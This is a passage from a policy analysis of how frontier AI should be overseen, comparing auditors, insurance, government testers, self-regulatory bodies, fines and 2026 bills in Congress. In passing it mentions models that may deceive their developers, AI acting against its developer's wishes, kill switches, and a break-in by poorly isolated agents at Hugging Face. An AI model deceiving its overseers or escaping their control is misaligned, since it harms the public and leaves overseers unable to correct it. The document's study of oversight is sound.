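Cooling-off periods address the last of the five questions by temporarily barring auditors from jobs at companies they have audited. They also make auditing less attractive in a field already short of experts. A less restrictive rule would require auditors to disclose job offers immediately and withdraw from the audit if they want to consider one.

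| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The developer can't select or replace the auditor | Who pays, and where staff work next |
| Pooled funding | A fund selects and pays | Who controls the fund |
| Licensing and rating | A bad auditor can lose its right to work | Shopping among licensed auditors |
| Cooling-off period | Staff can't go straight to the developer | Selection, pay and publication |
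| Compulsory insurance | The insurer loses money if it overlooks a danger | Shopping among insurers, and losses beyond the insurer's means |

None of these remedies guarantees publication. Anthropic would generally leave evaluators free to publish anything, including complaints about how the developer treated them, except confidential information. A license could require every audit contract to include that freedom.

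### Replacing hired auditors with insurance

AI Frontiers would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. An auditor that misses a danger may lose only its reputation, but an insurer has to pay for the damage. It therefore has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more.

Insurers have worked to improve safety in other fields. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. LawAI, a research institute, points to car insurers that pay for safety training and research on headlights. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers, which would enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents.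 Because policyholders own a mutual insurer, each developer would have a financial reason to object to a careless rival, but the developers might also agree to keep standards low for everyone.

One objection is that insurers don't know which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such controls. A law could give a developer's insurer the right to inspect, but the insurer would then need the same scarce experts as an auditor.

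Some insurers are already avoiding the risk. Insurance Business's *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that standard forms for excluding AI from policies took effect in January 2026 and that policies specifically for AI remain unusual.

Rare disasters are especially hard to price. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year if its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, but only $100 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help an insurer tell which estimate is right, because the chance of ten such years is 99% in the first case and 99.9% in the second.

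An insurer, like a developer, can't lose more than it is worth. If it has $10 billion and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, its expected loss is $10 million a year, one hundredth of society's. Requiring it to hold more money would help, but LawAI notes that volatile losses already force insurers to keep large reserves, which limits how much risk they can take.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests passing some of this risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would raise more money than insurers have, but they would not provide the missing evidence about how likely a disaster is, and no payment could compensate for human extinction.

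Insurance looks most useful for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for, such as a model breaking into another company's servers. Even for these, it works only if the law makes developers liable. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, makes a similar distinction in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. It would require verification for catastrophic risks and encourage it for ordinary harm to people and property through incentives, including access to insurance. It concedes that competition among verifiers fits the voluntary part better.

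### When the checker works for the government

A government tester doesn't depend on developers for its fees, but it can depend on politicians. In October 2026, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials of CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that center officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

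Judged by the five questions, the center has other weaknesses. The administration chooses the center's director, and in April it hired one and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of the parent institute to do both jobs. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and can hardly match developers' salaries. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

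None of this proves that anyone changed a test result. Supporters of the new arrangement think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. But the White House also promotes the American AI industry, and outsiders cannot check for political interference in reports they never see.

Congress has less power to protect such an agency than it once seemed to have. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a legal cause. The commission makes rules, investigates companies and sues them, and the same principle would probably apply to an AI regulator with similar powers. The decision overruled a 1935 case that courts had at first applied broadly to protect boards of this kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future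 of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

The majority argues that if the president can't remove an official who enforces the law, voters can't hold the president accountable for what that official does. The Court adds that such officials are often not independent anyway, but more obedient to Congress. But a president who wants to win an AI race with China could dismiss an AI regulator for slowing development.

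The decision did not settle the status of the Federal Reserve, and in a separate case the Court found that the administration had dismissed a Fed official without giving her a chance to argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The majority also accepted that some offices may have no executive power. The members of a body that only tested models and published the results might therefore keep some protection from dismissal, but they would probably lose it if Congress let the body block releases. Making the body private may not help, since the Court cited its earlier ruling on the accounting board created in 2002 as support for presidential control.

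Congress could still require a testing agency to publish its results by a fixed date, which would make a failure to publish easier to notice. It could also avoid relying on one tester. The president can't dismiss the heads of state agencies or of Britain's AI Security Institute, which publishes its own findings on American models. But a foreign institute needs the developer or the US government to give it access to a model before release.

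## Choosing the oversight body

An independent auditor can show that a developer broke the rules, but someone else has to write the rules and act on the findings. In mid-2026 the leading companies disagreed about who should do this. Anthropic wants a government agency that can stop a release, OpenAI wants a government tester that can only advise, and Google wants an industry-funded regulator under government supervision. An older academic proposal would leave most of the work to private regulators that compete for customers.

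### Four designs

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who decides on a release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that can block (Amodei) | Congress and the agency, with developers writing their own safety frameworks | Independent evaluators | The agency can block or withdraw a model | Government for the agency; government and industry for evaluators |
| Evaluator that advises (OpenAI) | Congress, with CAISI setting standards for testing | CAISI, and assessors it certifies | The developer | Government for CAISI; developers hire their yearly auditors |
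| Supervised self-regulatory organization (Google, Hassabis, Bessent) | The organization, under a government agency | The organization or outside auditors | The organization, once its tests become compulsory | Mostly the industry |
| Licensed private regulators (Hadfield) | Government sets outcomes, and private regulators turn them into technical requirements | The private regulator that the developer picks | The private regulator, which can lose its license | Developers, through fees |

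According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wants qualified third parties to test models for the four dangers on Anthropic's list, and an agency that can block or withdraw a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft. Of the four designs, this one most clearly gives public officials the final say. Critics expect it to be slow. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks compared it to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. Anthropic accepts that lawmakers could start with a lighter version and strengthen it as models and evaluators improve.

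OpenAI's plan would eventually require a CAISI evaluation before the release of the most capable models, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself what to do. There is a case for this while the tests are still unreliable, because a veto based on bad tests would stop safe models and pass dangerous ones. But the plan would also let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or computers, so anyone who wanted weak oversight could get it by keeping CAISI's budget as small as it is now.

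Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. At first, professional audit firms would use a predefined set of documents to check once a year whether each developer had followed its own framework. The developer could respond to the findings before the report became final, and only the FARO would receive the report. Tests against common standards would come later. In its early years, a FARO would therefore mostly oversee compliance reviews, not audits of a developer's whole organization.

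Hassabis would give his standards body a larger role. It would test models itself, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories, and could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, objects that the plan needs a "clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to compulsory testing (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI*).

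The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, described the fourth design in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government licenses several private regulators, and each developer must buy the services of one. The government sets a target outcome, and the regulators look for the cheapest way to achieve it. In theory they can't attract customers by being lax, because a regulator whose customers miss the target loses its license. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) gives the accident rate of self-driving cars as an example of a target. Like other outcome standards, such targets work for harms common enough to count but not for catastrophes that have never happened.

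How the government pays these regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which regulators earn a bounty only for catching unsafe developers. Developers then adjust their conduct to how hard the regulators look, which leaves regulators little reason to invent better tests. The paper recommends paying every regulator except those that missed unsafe conduct they should have found. The government would therefore have to recheck some of the regulators' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

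### A detailed design for self-regulation

Google and Hassabis left open most of the details that determine whether a self-regulatory organization works. Thomas (2026) fills in many of them in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

Any American developer with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them, partly because foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed for some tests. The supervising agency would decide when to change the threshold, since the members could otherwise set it to suit themselves.

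Thomas would turn CAISI into the supervisor and keep it in the Commerce Department. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, knows more about supervising such bodies but lacks the expertise to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The supervisor would approve the organization's rules and budget, hear appeals, and could punish the organization itself for failing to enforce its rules.

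Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. On a board like that, the industry governors need only two independent votes to win, so a small change in the independents' sympathies could give the industry control. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) warns of this kind of "composition drift".

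Thomas's method of choosing independent governors may make the problem worse. Each candidate would need a majority of the independent governors and a majority of the industry governors. This should produce governors whom developers respect, but five of the ten industry governors could block anyone they considered too strict. A safer rule would let the industry object to only a few candidates.

Once the organization has written rules that satisfy the law, its members have little reason to write more. Thomas would therefore let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the organization's response was inadequate. The industry would usually prefer to write the rule itself. To stop a politicized supervisor from taking over, the law would limit the subjects it could address and let courts review its reasons.

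Enforcement would work in a similar way. The organization's staff would examine developers, including the models they use only internally, and impose lighter sanctions, while the supervisor could step in directly for major violations. Thomas expects members to welcome scrutiny of their rivals. That is plausible while each member hopes to benefit, but half a dozen companies that all expect to be investigated at some point might also learn to go easy on each other.

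The money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The levy would therefore also cover foreign and open-weight models that run on American computers, and no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. If providers earned $200 billion a year (an invented figure), a levy of 0.1% would pay for 200 engineers. The levy would not fully separate the regulator from the companies it regulates, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also build models. Thomas's legal minimum for the levy is therefore important, because it would prevent them from underfunding the regulator.

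Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, doubts that an organization like this could stay both powerful and private. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman wanted stock exchanges to govern themselves while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". In 1975, after self-regulation left gaps, Congress gave the SEC much more control over the rules and penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court also favored more SEC control, finding that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a member, Alpine Securities, before the SEC reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*.

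An AI organization that barred a model from the market would raise the same objection. Congress would probably have to provide for prompt government review, so the private body would be fast at updating tests but not necessarily at barring a model, which is the decision that matters most. Thomas also relies on the president being unable to dismiss a private board. Even if courts agreed, a president could pressure the board through the supervisor, which controls its budget.

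### What became of the Bessent plan

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the United States seemed likely to get a regulator of this kind. In July, three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator under the SEC. According to the report, reprinted in Claims Journal, the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan and Trump had not yet seen it. It was still unclear who would fund the regulator and what it would test. Supporters of a FINRA for AI included Senator Dave McCormick, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), and even Sacks preferred it to direct regulation.

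Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that work on it had stopped. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, also described the delay on 28 August. The idea was still under discussion in mid-September, when Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, described a version that would report to a Treasury official instead of the SEC. That week Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

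On 25 September Trump said he would not make Bessent his AI czar because he wanted him to stay at the Treasury. He planned to appoint an AI adviser and create an "AI force", but gave no details (The Straits Times, *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*, 2026). Four days later he and the six companies signed the Accord, which has no regulator. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

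Nobody has explained publicly why the plan stalled. Rivalry between departments or Trump's dislike of regulation may have been the cause. Wide support among chief executives was not enough, and a later president could easily have abolished a regulator created by executive order.

### How similar bodies have performed

Google cites FINRA and the electricity grid's reliability body, NERC, as models for its FARO. Other industries provide further examples, including two clear failures.

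| Arrangement | Government power behind it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, US chemical industry, from 1988 | None within the program | Members cut pollution no faster than other companies, though they may have had fewer accidents |
| NERC with voluntary standards, 1968 to 2007 | None | The 2003 blackout cut off about 50 million people |
| NERC with compulsory standards, since 2007 | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | No blackout on that scale since, but severe winter failures in Texas in 2021 |
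| INPO, US nuclear industry, since 1979 | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Far fewer emergency shutdowns and no second meltdown |
| FINRA and its predecessor, since 1939 | The SEC | Routine inspection and discipline, with repeated complaints of leniency |
| Boeing employees certifying the 737 MAX | The FAA | Two crashes that killed 346 people |

The American chemical industry adopted a program called **Responsible Care** after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Companies promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but for years no outsider checked and no company lost its membership for breaking them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their toxic emissions no faster than nonmembers, and perhaps more slowly. Later research by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that members had substantially fewer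 accidents. One explanation is that an accident damages a company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbors. If so, voluntary rules for AI should work better against failures that hurt the developer than against those that mainly hurt others.

**NERC.** Utilities founded NERC after a large blackout in 1965 and followed its standards voluntarily. In August 2003 a company in Ohio failed to trim trees near its power lines and didn't notice that its alarms had stopped working. The resulting blackout spread across eight states and Ontario. Investigators found that the company had violated several NERC standards, but NERC could not fine it. In 2005 Congress authorized compulsory standards, which took effect in 2007 with fines of up to $1 million a day. The move from voluntary to compulsory rules took almost 40 years and came only after the 2003 blackout, which supports Bengio's demand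 for a timetable.

NERC has been slow to set standards, even though its rules are compulsory. After a freeze in 2011 disabled power plants in Texas, federal and NERC staff recommended protecting plants against cold. The industry still had no compulsory standard for this in February 2021, when another freeze cut power to more than four million homes and businesses and over 200 people died. Unlike the SEC, which can rewrite FINRA's rules itself, FERC has to order NERC to propose a standard and, as Thomas points out, can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate.

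**INPO.** The nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. A typical reactor had several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Stricter government rules and growing experience also contributed to the decline.

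INPO had the backing of a government regulator. For years INPO had complained about poor management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives left. Joseph Rees tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's belief that another accident at any plant could end nuclear power everywhere.

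AI developers are only partly in that position. A disaster at one company could bring strict regulation on all of them, which gives each a reason to care about the others' conduct. But most nuclear utilities of the 1980s sold electricity in separate territories, so a company could shut a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a rival. The utilities could also share lessons freely. An AI developer that delays a model may lose business within weeks, and sharing its safety methods can reveal how it builds its models.

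**FINRA.** In the 1990s FINRA's predecessor failed to act while dealers on the Nasdaq stock market kept trading costs artificially high. The SEC censured it in 1996 and made it separate its regulators from the market they policed. Complaints of leniency continue. Kahn quotes a former FINRA enforcement chief who thinks some large firms find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply properly. In its first year with the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", FINRA labeled none, though a consulting firm identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. The consulting firm advises lawyers in securities cases, so it may be inclined to see more misconduct.

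**Boeing.** The 737 MAX tests Amodei's model, because the FAA had full power to keep the plane from flying. For decades the FAA had let manufacturers' employees certify parts of their companies' aircraft, and flying became very safe in that time. But with the 737 MAX, it handed over most of the certification work to Boeing, which was hurrying to match a new Airbus plane and wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators. During development, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software much more powerful without telling the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements. The software forced two planes into fatal dives, in October 2018 and March 2019. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve these employees individually and penalizes managers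 who interfere with them.

### Why some of them worked

The more successful arrangements had a government regulator that could act when the industry did not. Responsible Care and the voluntary NERC had no such regulator. The FAA had that power but still failed, because it relied on Boeing to tell it what had changed. A regulator also needs its own experts and the right to examine a product directly. An AI agency could repeat the FAA's mistake if it could block releases but learned about models only from evaluators chosen by developers.

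How much members lose from each other's failures and whether they compete also matter. INPO had the best conditions on both counts. Frontier developers are closer to Boeing, with one or two strong rivals and a large reward for being first. INPO is therefore weak evidence that a self-regulatory organization for AI can be trusted without a strong supervisor.

These are a few well-known cases, most without a comparison group, so they are better evidence of how each kind of body can fail than of how often it does. None of the bodies had to judge a product as poorly understood as a frontier model. A grid engineer can predict which tree will touch a power line with more confidence than anyone can yet predict which model will deceive its developer.

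Gadinis uses accounting as a model for keeping technical expertise while reducing industry control. The profession created an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, the committee became a board whose full-time members had given up their ties to firms and were paid by a separate foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. For AI, Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar industry funding for whoever writes the standards, while letting developers pay for shared testing tools. Either arrangement would give Google's FARO less influence over the rules than Google proposes.

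### Would large firms shut out their competitors?

Regulatory capture can produce strict rules as well as weak ones, because established companies may prefer rules that they can afford and their competitors can't. The Washington Examiner article warns that an AI regulator could become a "cartel for the largest labs". Google also cites professional licensing bodies as models. Dentists controlled one such body, North Carolina's dental board, which ordered cheaper teeth-whitening businesses to close. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board could be sued under antitrust law, because practicing dentists ran it and the state did not actively supervise them.

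Open-weight developers have the most to fear from a board of closed-model companies. If the rules required every developer to monitor its users and withdraw a model when something went wrong, OpenAI could comply, but a company that publishes its weights could do neither once people had downloaded them. The rule would effectively ban open models without mentioning them. A ban might be right for a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, but a board of closed-model companies should not make that decision.

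Supporters of self-regulation have several replies:

- Only the most capable models would face the rules, and Hassabis would give open-source developers seats on the board.
- Start-ups that train frontier models would vote on the rules, and Thomas thinks the cost of taking part is small beside the cost of frontier computing.
- Members would elect the industry governors, so a single large company could not control their seats.
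- The supervisor would set the rules for open-weight models and keep a register of those that had passed tests at public expense.

The exemption for weaker models is the strongest reply, provided the boundary rises as frontier models improve. Seats for open-source representatives help less, since one or two governors can't outvote the rest. Under the register, companies could deploy only the listed open models and would have to promise that they hadn't weakened the models' safeguards. A small company might avoid open models altogether rather than take that legal risk.

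Frazier put the objection to Google's Kent Walker in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Walker answered that regulators should learn from earlier bodies about boards and incentives, and that keeping standards up to date requires people from the cutting edge. That is a good argument for consulting the companies, but not for giving them votes. The Washington Examiner article suggests ending any compulsory scheme after five years unless Congress renews it. A deadline would make lawmakers check for a cartel, but companies that dislike the rules could wait for them to expire.

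### The case for existing agencies and courts

A new body may be unnecessary if existing ones can do the job. Google would rely on current law for AI below the frontier, such as chatbots used by children. Existing agencies already have staff, legal powers and knowledge of their fields, and companies have had less chance to shape them around AI. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, courts have a further advantage, because a president can't dismiss a federal judge for ruling against a company he favors or for one he dislikes. Courts can also force a company to hand over internal documents.

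The government can stop a frontier model with its existing powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily. But the government had no published safety standard for using them this way, both Anthropic and OpenAI called its demands excessive, and informal negotiations ended the restrictions. Thomas describes this approach as "episodic" and "reactive". Courts are more predictable but usually become involved after the damage is done, as with California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack.

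Frazier proposes a compromise in which Congress would charter several small private evaluation bodies, each under an agency that already knows its field. One for cybersecurity might answer to the agency that protects critical infrastructure, and one for biology to the health department. CAISI would define which models count as frontier and set minimum tests for all of them. Private experts could develop tests and carry out audits, but any order punishing a company or blocking a model would have to come from a government agency or be reviewed by one before it took effect.

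This would spread power more widely and make each body harder to capture. It suits dangers that fit within one field, but not loss of control, because no existing agency is responsible for AI that acts against its developer's wishes. Developers might also steer their models toward the most lenient body, a risk Frazier acknowledges.

### When each design is the better choice

An agency that can block releases is the best choice when one model could do irreversible harm, because only a decision before release can prevent that harm. The agency needs its own testers, because otherwise it would depend on the developer's account of the model. It also needs a route of appeal and a published standard. Without a standard, a president could use the agency to punish a company for political reasons.

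As long as tests are too unreliable to justify a veto, an advisory evaluator makes more sense. It needs enough money to finish its evaluations on time and the freedom to publish them. America's transportation accident investigators can only make recommendations, yet companies and regulators adopt most of them, partly because the findings are public and other agencies can turn them into rules. An evaluator of AI models would have much less influence if no one could act on its warnings.

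Self-regulation is most useful when companies hold the necessary knowledge, rules need updating every few months, and Congress won't pay the salaries that experts command. It requires a supervisor that can override the self-regulatory organization and inspect developers itself. If the supervisor is weak or sees its main job as promoting the industry, an ordinary agency would be safer, though slower.

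Licensed private regulators work well when harms happen often enough to measure, as errors in medical advice do, and when the market has enough regulators for the government to drop a bad one. For rare catastrophes, the government would have to recheck so much of their work that it might as well run the tests itself. Existing agencies and courts are enough for harms that the law already covers and money can repair.

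A country can also combine these designs. Private experts could write and update the tests, a government laboratory could repeat a sample of them, and an agency could decide whether to block a release. This would separate the people with the most technical knowledge from those with the power to block a release. It would also need an act of Congress. Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president could sponsor a voluntary industry body and make compliance with its standards a condition of government contracts. Such a body could start developing tests immediately, but, like the early NERC, it could not compel a company that was willing to forgo the contracts.

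## Giving the watchdog power to act

American officials have weak penalties for breaches of AI safety rules and much stronger powers that are not tied to any safety rule. The largest fine in the three state laws is $3 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about half an hour. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two models for more than two weeks, although the government had published no safety standard for such an order. A watchdog needs penalties that developers would take seriously and clear rules about when it may impose them.

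### Six remedies

| Remedy | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The watchdog publishes what it found. | The developer can ignore it. |
| Correction order | The developer must repair a particular fault by a deadline. | It needs a penalty behind it. |
| Fine | The developer pays for a violation. | A rich company may treat it as a business cost. |
| Bar on new releases | The developer can't release another model until it complies. | It may not cover models used inside the company. |
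| Withdrawal | The developer must restrict or shut down a model already in use. | Customers lose a service, and copies of open models stay in circulation. |
| Liability | A court makes the developer compensate the people it harmed. | It comes after the harm and can't exceed what the developer is worth. |

A watchdog needs mild remedies as well as severe ones. If its only option were to shut down a model that millions of people use, it would probably do nothing about a late risk report, and developers would soon learn they could send reports late.

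The right remedy also depends on where the danger is. A bar on new releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but a correction order to isolate the agents properly might have, if anyone had inspected the test in time.

Withdrawal works only if the developer can shut the model down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or stop them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). No order can recall an open model, so the decision before its release matters most.

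### Anthropic's triggers and safeguards

Anthropic proposes that an agency could act against a developer after any of four violations:

1. The developer did not complete and publish the required model documentation, risk report or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found that its models pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards on.

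The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers these powers as options for lawmakers, along with three safeguards against overreach:

- **Court enforcement.** The agency would have to sue to obtain a remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could act first, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.
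- **Limited discretion.** The agency could act only on the four violations, and not on its own view of the risk.
- **Equal treatment.** The agency would hold equally capable models to the same standard, ignore anything unrelated to a model's dangers or test record, and face quick review in court.

Equal treatment has few drawbacks and guards against the worst abuse. Court enforcement is slow, though the emergency exception shortens the delay. Limited discretion is the most doubtful of the three. If government testers found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and the developer and its evaluator had both missed this, the agency could not act because none of the four violations would have occurred. A better rule would let the agency rely on its own tests if it disclosed them to the developer and a court could review them within days.

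Anthropic's later lobbying suggests that it would accept less than this. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, one of the main bills in Congress, and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

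### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Introduced in July and since revised | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
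| Approval before release | Not required | Required for advanced models | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Emergency power | In the July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk | The government could block dangerous models | The Commerce Secretary could halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law |
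| Liability | No special rule reported | No special rule reported | Developers answer for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| Start | In the July version, 180 days to write the main rules | No date reported | 18 months for most measures |

The FRONTIER Act interferes least with developers, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, which would give the most protection against a hasty release but make every developer wait if the regulator fell behind. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would have the government test models itself, and it covers models a company uses only internally. This makes it the only one clearly aimed at accidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

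The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its start date. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028, several generations of models later. The emergency power would fill part of the gap, but the Commerce Secretary would have to decide what was too dangerous with no standards yet in place.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unfinished bills lapse with it, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but Obernolte has not signed on to the revised version. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. The bills would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override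 a veto.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Earlier in the year, a draft called the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Keeping state laws also lets states act if a president tells the Commerce Department not to.

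### How large a fine has to be

As in the two-developer example, a fine deters only if its expected cost exceeds what the violation saves. Suppose a company with revenue of $50 billion a year could skip a safety test that would delay its next model by a month. (Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).) If the delay would cost the company 5% of its monthly revenue of about $4.2 billion, skipping the test saves about $208 million. If the regulator catches half of such violations, the fine must exceed $208 million ÷ 0.5, or about $417 million.

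| Rule | Largest fine for this company | Compared with $417 million |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | $3 million for a repeated violation | 0.7% |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | $1 million per violation per day, or $30 million for a 30-day violation | 7% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion | 3.6 times as much |

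The figure for the FRONTIER Act comes from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A 2025 Senate bill also used daily fines, of at least $1 million, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. At that minimum, a violation would have to last 417 days before the fine was large enough. Daily fines suit a developer that refuses to hand over a document, because the fine keeps rising until it does, but they suit a skipped test less well, because the violation may be over before anyone notices.

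Only the EU's maximum fine is high enough to deter the company in this example, and it would still be high enough if the regulator caught just 14% of violations. But this result depends heavily on how much a delay costs. If customers left for a rival during that month and the company lost 5% of its annual revenue, skipping the test would save $2.5 billion, and a $1.5 billion fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain. Actual fines may also be lower than the maximum, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

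Fines tied to revenue, which Anthropic also favors, grow with the company. In the first example, the necessary fine is about 0.8% of annual revenue whatever the company's size. The penalty from a ban on new releases also grows with the company. If skipping a test saves a month and the regulator catches half of violations, the ban must last more than two months for the expected delay to exceed the time saved. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of the model's value.

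Punishing individuals can also deter companies that could easily pay a fine, because executives would have to serve any prison sentence themselves. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, violating an emergency order could lead to a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison, according to PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. The threat of prison should apply only to clear orders, because executives who could be imprisoned for violating a vague one might withhold models that were safe and useful.

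### Intervention without published rules

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told officials to set up a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models before release. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the order stated that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing". Ten days later, the government restricted two models without using the voluntary system.

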